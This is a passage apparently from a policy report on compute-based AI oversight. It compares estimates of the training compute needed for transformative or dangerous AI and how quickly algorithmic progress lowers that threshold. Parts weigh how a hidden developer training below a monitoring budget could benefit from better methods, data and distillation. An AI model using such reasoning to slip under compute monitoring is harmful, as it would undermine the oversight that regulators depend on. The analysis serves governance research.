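3. If the perfect judge decides once the odds reach ten to one, the remainder must be at most ln(10) ÷ 400, or about 0.006 per token.
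4. With Epoch AI's constants (A = 306, B = 411, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the cheapest model that reaches this has about 8 × 10^14 parameters and 2 × 10^18 training tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, it takes roughly 10^34 FLOP.

The result is extremely sensitive to the text length, because the compute rises with about the 6.5th power of that length. The estimate falls to about 2 × 10^27 FLOP with 2,000 tokens and rises to about 4 × 10^40 with 222,000. The range of lengths came from an internal poll at Epoch AI, as did the factor of 53, which Epoch calls perhaps the most subjective input. The Direct Approach avoids having to decide what to count in a brain, but it depends on how many pages a careful reader needs, so its estimate is hardly any more certain than those based on the brain.

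Epoch AI calls the result a "soft upper bound" because training a model to write indistinguishably from humans is only one way to make it reason well, and other ways may need less compute. For example, a model might do excellent research without writing like a person. Epoch AI therefore shrank its distribution towards 10^25 FLOP, keeping five sevenths of the distance in orders of magnitude, so that 10^34 becomes about 10^31. It also made values near 10^25 less likely, since no training run of that size had produced transformative AI.

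The bound depends on the scaling law holding many orders of magnitude beyond the models used to fit it. Epoch AI acknowledges that those models were trained on internet text, not scientific papers. The training run in the calculation would also need about six million times GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, and nobody has that much text. MIRI adds that a loss figure means nothing until somebody ties it to a capability that matters, and that scaling laws assume fixed methods and data, while the field's methods and data are changing.

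Even if the upper bound on R were reliable, it would be of limited use to a supervisor, who needs a lower bound to know that monitoring works. Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, defended the biological anchors in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. The bound that matters there is also an upper bound, since the anchors describe a brute-force route and a cleverer one would need less compute. These estimates give reasons to think that transformative AI is possible with a certain amount of compute, but very little reason to think it is impossible with less.

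### Davidson's model and its revision

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy based its compute requirement on the biological anchors but applied it to a different target, AI that could readily perform about 100 per cent of cognitive tasks. His central estimate was 10^36 FLOP using 2020 methods. He called the exact amount highly uncertain and focused mainly on the period before AI reaches that level, when it automates a growing share of work, including the work of improving AI. He guessed that a model that could automate 20 per cent of tasks would need four orders of magnitude less compute than one that could automate all of them, and that a model that could automate 1 per cent would need six orders of magnitude less.

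That makes the estimate partly testable. If full automation takes 10^36 FLOP, then automating 1 per cent of tasks should take about 10^30. In 2025 *Takeoff speeds update* compared this figure with the leading models of late 2024. It put their training at about 10^27 "effective" FLOP, which is the compute they would have needed with the methods available at the starting date of Davidson's model. It judged that they could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, which means they had passed the 1 per cent mark with roughly a thousandth of the expected compute.

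The update therefore kept Davidson's distances between levels of automation but changed the starting point. On his scale, going from 2.5 per cent to full automation takes a little over five orders of magnitude more effective compute, so the requirement for full automation fell from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP. This change, together with faster growth in compute and methods, moved the model's date for full automation from 2040 to about 2030.

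*Takeoff speeds update* says the 2.5 per cent figure is hard to ground empirically and considers anything from 1 to 10 per cent reasonable. Lowering it to 1 per cent only slightly more than doubles the requirement, to 5 × 10^32. The distance of six orders of magnitude matters far more, and it rests on comparisons such as how animals' behaviour changes with brain size. The update does start from AI systems whose usefulness people can observe, which neither Cotra nor the Direct Approach could do at the time, so researchers can use later models to correct its estimate.

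### The low-compute case

Some researchers think all these figures are far too high. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how the brain learns, argues that 10^14 FLOP per second would probably be enough to run a human-level AI, which is less than a good gaming card provides. If such a system also learned as quickly as a person, in about a billion seconds of experience, its training would take 10^23 FLOP. Using Cotra's estimate of the brain's speed instead raises the total to 10^24 FLOP. Two hundred H100s could perform even that much computation in about five months.

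The case depends on three premises. First, the brain does not do much more computation than estimates based on its synapses. Second, most human ability comes from what people learn in their lifetimes, with little knowledge present at birth. Third, researchers can find a learning method about as good as the brain's, which today's language models lack. The size of the genome supports the second premise, since 750 million bytes leave little room for inborn knowledge.

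Cotra objects mostly to the last two. Machines in 2020 needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 100 human lifetimes of reading, OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 on 200 lifetimes of play, and AlphaStar on 10,000. Babies may also be born with a rough understanding of faces, language and the physical world that a machine would have to acquire. Cotra also cites a comparison of human technology with its counterparts in nature, which found that artefacts typically cost three to five orders of magnitude more to make. This evidence makes it unlikely that researchers in 2020 were about to find a brain-like method, though it doesn't show that one is impossible.

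Her argument from the market is weaker here. Companies would no doubt have paid for a cheap transformative model if they had known how to train one, but they couldn't use a method that no one had discovered. The absence of such a model shows that the methods of the day were inadequate, so we can't infer from it how little compute a better method would take.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, makes a more general objection. According to the retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he distrusted the anchors and expected a change of approach that no smooth rate of progress would capture, just as nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 but somebody could in 1920. He thought that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better first. Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism concerns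 assumptions about how AI will develop that Cotra's report explicitly does not make. By 2026 the retrospective had found no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky expected, though it says he was right that Cotra's dates were too late.

For monitoring, the two sides differ less than they seem to, because R depends on the methods available at the time. If Byrnes is right, R may still be 10^30 FLOP today, because nobody knows the brain's method, and would drop to 10^23 or 10^24 when somebody discovered it. The low-compute case is therefore mainly a warning that R could fall by many orders of magnitude at once. A supervisor who had measured years of steady decline could not predict such a drop from the trend.

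### Converting an estimate to today's methods

An estimate that assumes the methods of 2020 is too high for 2026. To convert it, one divides by the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, g, once for each year that has passed:

R(2026) = R(2020) ÷ g^6

What Cotra's 2020 estimate implies for 2026 depends on the rate of progress, which the next section examines. The middle of her distribution is roughly 10^35 FLOP. If progress cuts the requirement by a factor of 3 a year, six years reduce it to about 10^32 FLOP. At a factor of 10 a year, they reduce it to 10^29. *Transformative AI and Compute* reports that Cotra herself assumed the requirement would halve every two to three years. At that pace, it would have fallen only four- to eightfold, to somewhat over 10^34.

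Some combinations of starting figure and yearly rate of decline can't be right. At a factor of 60 a year, the top of the range that Barnett cites, 10^35 would already have shrunk to about 2 × 10^24. That is less than the training compute of gpt-oss-120B, and no model of that size has transformed the world. A rate of 60 can be right only if the starting figure is higher, or if the necessary methods exist but nobody has yet combined them in one training run. The same problem arises for the lifetime anchor at much lower rates, since a factor of 3 a year reduces its 10^28 to 10^25, about the size of the largest training run of 2023.

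The estimate of today's R therefore depends on the rate at which R is assumed to fall. Converting an old estimate with a high rate gives a low R for today, and the same rate then makes R fall quickly from there. Suppose the unmonitored budget is 10^24 FLOP. If R falls by a factor of 3 a year, the margin in 2026 is about eight orders of magnitude and lasts 17 years. If R falls by a factor of 10 a year, the margin is five orders of magnitude and lasts five years. A forecaster who overlooked this dependence and used 10^32 FLOP for today's R in both cases would get eight years instead of five at the faster rate, and so understate the spread.

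The connection is looser for estimates that start from recent models. The estimate of 2 × 10^32 in *Takeoff speeds update* is about 200,000 times the effective compute of a leading model of late 2024. If such a model took 5 × 10^25 actual operations, a round figure chosen for the example, then R with the methods of late 2024 is 10^31. Two years later, R is about 10^30 if methods improve by a factor of 3 a year, and 10^29 if they improve by a factor of 10. The two rates give answers one order of magnitude apart, compared with three in the conversion from 2020. How far those models were from full automation remains uncertain, but better measurements of what current models can do could reduce that uncertainty.

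| Estimate | Kind of danger | Methods assumed | Range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | cyber attack, by OpenAI's classification | 2026 | at most Astra's training compute, which is unpublished |
| ESM3 and Evo 2 | strong biology models, not known to give decisive help with a weapon | 2024–2025 | 1 to 2 × 10^24 |
| MIRI's proposed limit | superintelligence | those in use when the treaty begins | a gamble that R is above 10^24 |
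| Byrnes, and the unadjusted lifetime count | human-level AI | a brain-like method not yet discovered | 10^23 to 10^24 |
| Cotra | transformative AI | 2020 | medians from 10^28 to 10^41, middle near 10^35 |
| Epoch AI's Direct Approach | AI that can do scientific research | 2023 | soft upper bound near 10^34 before Epoch AI's downward adjustment; 10^27 to 10^41 as the text length varies |
| Davidson, for Open Philanthropy | automation of all cognitive work | 2020 | central figure 10^36 |
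| *Takeoff speeds update* | automation of all cognitive work | Davidson's starting date, adjusted to the performance of 2024 models | 2 × 10^32 to 5 × 10^32 |

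## How fast the required compute falls

Researchers use existing models to estimate how much the required compute falls each year. For each model, they need a release date, an estimate of its training compute and a measure of its capability. Some find the models that reached a fixed score with the least training compute and fit a line through them. Others fit an equation that relates compute, capability and time across many models. Barnett cites a range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. The 60 matches a result from line-fitting, and the 3 matches a result from an equation.

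### A line through the cheapest models

Aaron Scher of MIRI fitted lines of this kind in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a score, such as 40.
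2. List every model that has reached it, in order of release.
3. Keep only the models that took less training compute than any earlier model on the list.
4. Plot the logarithm of their compute against their release dates and fit a straight line. Its slope is the number of orders of magnitude by which the requirement falls each year.
5. Repeat this for other scores and combine the slopes.

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth of the compute and did better on the benchmarks. At that rate, the required compute falls by 1.6 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 40.

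Scher used scores from 5 to 65, in steps of five, and models released between March 2023 and September 2025. He got a slope for twelve of the thirteen scores. At the median slope, the required compute falls by a factor of 16 a year (1.21 orders of magnitude). The weighted mean, using weights he chose himself, is a factor of 57 a year (1.76 orders of magnitude), which he rounds to 60. But each slope is based on only two to eight models, and the slopes range from a factor of 2 a year to a factor of 30,000.

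The factor of 30,000 is for a score of 45. xAI's Grok 3 reached that score first, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. Scher points out that methods did not become ten times more efficient in that week. The line stays very steep without Grok 3, so that model doesn't fully explain the factor. But leaving out the score of 45 altogether lowers the headline figure, a weighted mean, from 57 to about 25.

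Line-fitting therefore assumes that the first model to reach a score used about as much compute as the methods of the time needed. If its developer wasted compute, progress looks faster than it was. The method also depends on accurate compute estimates, and errors don't cancel out, because step 3 selects the lowest figures. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave a factor of about 200 a year, until he found that the database listed the wrong compute for a couple of models.

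Such a line measures catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed for capabilities that some model has already reached. Scher distinguishes this from frontier progress, the extent to which better methods help developers reach new capabilities. Catch-up may be faster because developers can train on a stronger model's output and know the goal is attainable. So for a danger that no model yet poses, R may fall more slowly than Scher's figures suggest. The catch-up rate applies once somebody has trained the first model that poses the danger.

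### An equation for compute, capability and time

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the loss on standard collections of text. They started from the scaling law behind Epoch AI's Direct Approach and assumed that better methods act like a larger model and more data:

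effective N = N × e^(a × t)

effective D = D × e^(b × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are yearly rates of improvement, estimated along with the other constants. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2 ÷ (a + b) years. The estimated halving time was 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The required compute therefore falls by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to 3.

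Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation. The ten that best predicted data not used to fit them gave a similar median, 7.8 months, but a much wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. According to Epoch AI, a later calculation with updated data again gave a factor of 3, but with a wider interval of 1.5 to 64.

The equation assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this could badly distort the result. If developers with small budgets tend to have better methods, their models do well despite the small budgets, and the fit underestimates how much a bigger budget helps. It then overestimates how much of the improvement over time came from better methods. If the developers with the biggest budgets have the best methods, the fit underestimates the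 contribution of better methods instead.

To see which error is more likely, Whitfill compared the benefit of more data in the historical record with its benefit in experiments that hold the methods fixed. He estimates, as a first pass, that the published exponential growth rate is about nine times too high. With the corrected rate, the required compute would halve in just over six years instead of 8.4 months, falling by a factor of only about 1.1 per year. Anson Ho, the study's first author, concedes that the criticism is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

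But a factor of 1.1 is hard to reconcile with some direct comparisons. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from this that methods improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. In a later study with two colleagues, Whitfill himself estimated a factor of 3 again, with an interval of 2 to 40.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* partly avoids Whitfill's problem by measuring the effect of compute separately. It combines 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and relates it to training compute, T:

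C = k × ln T + b

The constant k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The study first estimates k within families of models that one developer trained at several sizes with the same recipe, so that differences in method aren't mistaken for the effect of compute. It then uses k to calculate b for the other models and measures how fast b rises among the most capable ones. On average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, a year.

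Only three families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The estimate is very sensitive to k, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The k from Llama 2 gives a factor of 4 a year, and the k from Llama 3.1 gives 20. Including statistical uncertainty, the range across the three families is 1 to 50. Estimating k from every model with known compute narrows the range to 1.1 to 6.5, with a central estimate of 2.7. But newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so this approach probably attributes too much of the improvement to compute.

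### Why the estimates differ

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also includes a line-fitting analysis, in an appendix, as a less reliable method. Scher finds this judgment unconvincing because the line-fitting uses more models than the main analysis, which derives k from only twelve.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, argued in the comments on Scher's post that the high rates came mainly from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. He said their developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher reran the analysis without those two models, the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong, but he thought the drop in the mean was large given that one model probably caused it.

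Shah's other complaint, that the method is too sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter, is harder to answer. When Scher used only the most reliable compute estimates, the yearly fall in required compute ranged from a factor of 1.15 to about 19,400, depending on the score. When he added less reliable estimates, including the one for Grok 4, one score gave a factor above 10^16. Scher replied that he doesn't trust any particular number from the method either. His own forecast for the following year, which also takes the earlier literature into account, was a factor of 20, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

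DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 and took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and Shah each predicted the least compute that any model scoring 65 would have taken to train by 29 September 2026. Scher predicted about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and Shah predicted 3 × 10^23. Those are reductions by factors of 20 and 13, so the two men hardly disagree about how fast the required compute will fall.

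Shah and Scher disagree more about what the line means. Shah thinks it overstates progress because developers increasingly train for the benchmarks and test questions leak into training data over time. Newer models also reason at length before answering, which shifts some of the compute from training to inference. He still considers a factor of 3 too low for catch-up progress. Scher worries less about inference, since running a model for a dangerous task usually costs little compared with the budgets of the people who might attempt it.

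Post-training can make an estimate too low or too high. Ho and colleagues left out its benefits, so their factor of 3 probably understates total progress. Scher's scores include the benefits, but his compute figures mostly leave out the compute used for post-training. He believes post-training took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models he used. Where it took much more, as with Grok 4, leaving it out understates the compute used to train the model. There is too little public data to measure how fast post-training improves. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models reduced the compute needed on some benchmarks roughly tenfold, but that was a single step, and nobody knows how often to expect another.

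Distillation also makes models appear to need less compute than they do. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute, but that figure doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models known to be distilled from its main analysis. Scher includes them because developers will use whatever models exist. His choice fits a hidden developer who can get answers from a suitable stronger model, but a developer without that access can't count on the same reduction in compute.

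Prices offer a rough check from outside this debate. Scher cites a study that found the price of running a model at a fixed level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or about 3 after correcting for competition and cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares that 3 with Ho and colleagues' estimate and a guess of about 4 a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The price study measured inference and Ho and colleagues measured pre-training, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

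Anson Ho reviewed these estimates for Epoch AI in 2026. His best guess is that the compute required for all training, including post-training, falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. He says this guess might change from day to day. The interval is his judgement rather than the output of a statistical model, but it seems reasonable given such poor data.

| Estimate | What it covers | Factor per year | Range |
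|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%); 1.5 to 64 after the update |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | mostly pre-training | 6 | 1 to 50 across model families |
| Scher, results | catch-up progress, 2023–2025 | 16 (median) or 57 (weighted mean) | 2 to 30,000 across scores |
| Scher, forecast | catch-up progress, following year | 20 | 2 to 200 (80%) |
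| Ho for Epoch AI, best guess | all training | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

### Savings that grow with the training run

These rates all assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this on the Transformer, the design introduced in 2017 that most language models have used since. They removed improvements from a small modern Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two. Together they made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token after another. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

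Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers in a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The advantage of the Transformer grew with the amount of compute:

| Point of comparison | Compute an LSTM needs, relative to a Transformer |
|---|---|
| Modest performance, in the experiments | 7.9 times |
| Better performance, in the experiments | 29 times |
| Compute budgets of 2017 | about 77 times |
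| Compute budgets of 2023 (1.3 × 10^22 FLOP), extrapolated | 352 times |

The last figure is for Transformers that still follow a rule from 2020, known as Kaplan scaling, for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found a better division, called Chinchilla scaling. The old rule costs little in small runs and more in large ones, so this correction is also a scale-dependent improvement, a better method whose saving grows with the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues put it at a factor of 3.7 for 2023. The remaining improvements, which save about the same proportion at any size, add a factor of 2.6:

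352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Their more exact total for 2012 to 2023 is 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent improvements account for 88 per cent of this on a logarithmic scale. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* gives 91 per cent, from an earlier version of the paper that extrapolated to 2025 compute levels. Ho and colleagues' rate implies a total of about 22,000-fold, so the reconstruction leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

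If this account is right, past studies mistook a few inventions for a steady stream of them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes the mistake. Developers use the same new method with more compute each year, so its advantage over an old design grows. A researcher who compares each year's models with the old design sees that growth and wrongly concludes that people keep finding new methods. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern models of increasing size. The models' efficiency improves by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at a constant factor of two relative to an ordinary Transformer.

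Small runs have therefore gained much less than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better methods may have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20, or about 1.35 per year. But a hidden run could be far larger. A run of 10^24 FLOP would use nearly 80 times the 2023 compute budget in their calculation, so it would benefit fully from the Transformer. It would still miss most of the reduction from any future method that works best in even larger runs.

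An invented example shows how this would slow the fall of R. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 for a run of 10^20 FLOP, 100 for a run of 10^24 and 1,000 for a run of 10^28. A capability that used to take 10^28 FLOP now takes 10^25. A second method of the same kind starts from this smaller run, so it saves only a factor of about 180 and brings the requirement to 5.6 × 10^22. A third saves a factor of about 50, which brings it to about 10^21. Someone who had measured the first saving and expected it to repeat would have predicted 10^19, which is about a hundred times too low. The headline rate comes mostly from large models, so it may overstate how fast R falls as it approaches the unmonitored budget.

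The evidence for this comes from very small experiments. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure is extrapolated over five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues change the difference in scaling between the two designs by 25 per cent either way, the two scale-dependent improvements still account for most of the total, but the exact multiples could change considerably. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale Transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The study stops at 2023 and leaves out reasoning models and other advances in post-training.

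### Better data

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI finds this odd, because the designs of the two models aren't that different. Scale-dependent improvements may be part of the explanation, but they can't easily account for recent progress, since models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more naturally.

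Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the progress credited to algorithms came from better training data. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages. Now they use heavily processed text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks developers care about. Companies that supply such data have grown quickly, and one, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. Millidge thinks algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, for instance through reinforcement learning, but partly credits data even for that, because reinforcement learning works only if a model already succeeds often enough to earn some reward, and better training data got models to that point.

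Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest size, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Combining the newest data with the newest recipe improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. Multiplying the two separate savings would give 44, so here too the gains partly overlap.

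Patel and Han report a much lower yearly rate than Ho and colleagues' factor of 3. They suggest that their runs were too small to show the full benefit of newer designs, and they didn't test synthetic data or newly collected expert material. They also argue that better designs have been valuable mainly for making very large training runs possible, which a comparison at small sizes can't capture.

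Better data weakens the conclusion that small hidden runs benefit less than the headline rate implies. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas large models can learn from almost anything useful. If they are right, better data helps a small run at least as much as a large one. A hidden developer can also download the best public collections without training anything. But the collections in the experiment are mostly selections from the same archive of web pages, and better selection can improve the data only so far. To go further, the developer would need new material, perhaps written by a stronger model.

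## How far the fall could go, and whether restrictions would slow it

The rates in the previous section come from years when AI companies kept hiring researchers and buying chips. A regime strict enough to prevent dangerous training would limit chips and perhaps research too, so R might fall more slowly under it. R must also have a floor, since no method can train a capable system with almost no computation.

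### How low the requirement could go

The human brain is the best available clue to how little might be enough. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, consider an AI system that can do all the work of an AI company's researchers. They assume that it takes 10^28 FLOP to train, a tenth of what Epoch AI thinks the biggest company could manage by the end of the decade. They put a human lifetime of learning at 10^24, the same count as Cotra's lifetime anchor before her adjustments. Training the system would therefore be four orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning, and researchers who closed that gap would bring R down to:

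10^28 ÷ 10^4 = 10^24 FLOP

If R falls by a factor of 10 a year, it will fall by a factor of 10,000 in four years. If it falls by a factor of 3 a year, the same drop will take a little over eight years.

Both numbers in the division are uncertain, so Davidson and Houlden estimate the gap at two to six orders of magnitude. Holding the starting figure at 10^28 puts R at human efficiency between 10^22 and 10^26. Cotra's point about inborn knowledge applies here too.

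Human learning probably isn't the limit either. Davidson and Houlden list reasons a machine could learn more efficiently than a person and guess a factor for each. The largest factor, 10 to 100,000, comes from people's short lives relative to the size of their brains. A brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of experience, far fewer than it should by the scaling laws for language models. Better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals, 3 to 100. Together, all their factors come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. They lower the top to 10 because some of the gains may overlap, then add the gap between the system and human learning, for a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

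Taking 16 orders of magnitude off 10^28 leaves 10^12 FLOP, which an H100 performs in a thousandth of a second and which nobody thinks could train an AI researcher. The subtraction is wrong because the 6 to 16 orders describe how much more capable a system could become with the same training compute, while R depends on how much less compute an equally capable system would need. Davidson and Houlden think the possible reduction in compute could be much smaller. They call their estimate of the limits a massive remaining uncertainty. They also concede that such gains would be far bigger than any on record, since the best example they cite is a hundredfold improvement over three years in training a model like GPT-2.

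Supervisors therefore can't rely on their figures as a lower limit for R. But the brain seems to need only about 10^24, which is a reason to doubt that R will stop falling while it is still high enough for supervision to be easy.

### What past innovations needed

Researchers need compute to find better methods as well as to use them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much it takes to find them. Barnett listed 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in pre-training Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models these build on. For each innovation, he used the original paper to add up the operations for all the models trained in that research, and noted the speed of the hardware.

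The Transformer experiments, including the comparison runs, took 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight of Nvidia's older P100 chips. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, a single H100 would finish the same experiments in a little over a day.

| Innovation | What it does | Operations in the original experiments | Hardware, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | basic design of the model | 4 × 10^19 | 0.1 |
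| FlashAttention | speeds up a calculation inside the Transformer | 6 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| ZeRO | divides a model's memory among many chips | negligible | 50 |
| Tensor parallelism | divides each layer's calculations among chips | 7 × 10^22 | 64 |
| Chinchilla scaling | sets the balance between model size and data | 10^23 | not known |
| Multi-token prediction | trains the model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10^23 | not known |

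Nine of the 36 inventions took hardly any operations to develop. Eight of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors didn't have to train a whole model to check that it still learned. Some still needed many chips for a short time.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations a cap on research compute would have blocked. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have blocked about half. His table also gives the effect of looser caps:

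| Cap on operations | Innovations blocked, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| GPT-2's training compute | about half |
| 10^22 | 12 |
| 10^23 | 7 |
| 10^24 | none |

A cap of eight H100s would also have blocked about half of the innovations. The hardware is known for only 23 of them, and nine of these clearly exceed eight H100s. Seven of the nine are ways of spreading a training run over many chips, which a developer hiding a small cluster would need less than a large company would. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

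His figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later work that showed a method still helped in larger models. They also leave out post-training and whatever companies keep secret. Research is also taking more computing power. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, the number needed grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in this group will take 10^24 operations in 2028, and a cap that would have blocked none of the past innovations could block half of that year's.

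On the other hand, researchers under a cap would use their computing power more carefully, running smaller experiments and abandoning bad ideas sooner. Barnett thinks they might also turn to methods that take little computing power to develop and suit smaller systems. Those methods would help a hidden developer most, which would make a supervisor's job harder.

### Whether the most valuable methods need large experiments

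A count of innovations gives a minor refinement the same weight as the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues found that two scale-dependent improvements, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, account for most of the progress they could reconstruct. Barnett's cap at GPT-2's level would have blocked the experiments behind Chinchilla scaling but allowed those behind the Transformer, by far the more valuable of the two.

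Gundlach and colleagues nevertheless think that limits on compute could substantially slow progress. Researchers who can't do large training runs may not find out which methods are worth using, because some methods that help large models save little compute in small ones, or make them worse.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, expects restrictions on hardware to slow progress without stopping it. He gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs. It seemed unimportant when it appeared in 2019 because researchers tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, but it later became very useful in large ones. Josephson and his colleagues also tested several methods on a small version of GPT-2. Three that help at any size together cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 3.5, while he credits the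 Transformer with a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale.

Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though the world's chips now allow fewer runs at the size of the largest models. Josephson replies that the experiments leading companies call small have grown, and may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. If he is right, a cap of eight H100s per developer would hurt research much more than a cap of a thousand.

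US export controls limited DeepSeek's access to the best chips. Its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, compared with 31 million on faster chips for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. The shortage evidently didn't stop the company from finding better methods. But it had far more hardware than a strict regime would leave unmonitored, and Josephson notes that DeepSeek's most valuable methods work best at scale.

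### If research compute stops growing

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, approach the problem through a standard economic model of research:

yearly gain in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of the methods, and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. λ measures how much extra compute helps, and a larger β means that new improvements get harder to find more quickly. If E grows at a steady rate for long enough, A eventually grows at λ ÷ β times that rate. Halving the growth rate of E therefore halves the growth rate of A. R would then fall by half as many orders of magnitude each year, so a yearly drop by a factor of 10 would become a drop by a factor of about 3.

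Suppose instead that a treaty freezes E. Progress continues in this model, but each improvement takes longer than the last. If β is 0.5, an invented value, and R is falling tenfold a year when the freeze begins, the first tenfold reduction after that takes about two years, the second about six, and the third about nineteen.

The model assumes that experimental compute is the only limit on research. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, halving compute growth slows growth in the length of tasks AI can complete by about 45 per cent instead of 50. They also checked how task length rises with training compute within two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the length by roughly the same factor, about 2.8. This supports their account of training but doesn't show that experiments drive the discovery of new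 methods. Compute and efficiency both rose steadily over the same years, so it is hard to separate them using the historical record.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project used the group's forecasting model to estimate what would happen if all growth in training and experimental compute stopped at the start of 2027. An AI system able to automate coding would arrive in 2039 instead of 2030, making the wait from 2027 about four times as long. Lifland attributes roughly a factor of two to slower improvement in methods, which is the only part that affects R, and the rest to the lack of bigger training runs.

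A freeze slows progress gradually because researchers keep the chips they already have. Lifland's model assumes that ten times as much experimental compute makes research only about 2.5 times as productive, and that researchers would keep making progress, but more slowly as the missing growth in compute added up. The effect also depends on when the freeze starts, and one starting in 2029 would less than double the remaining wait.

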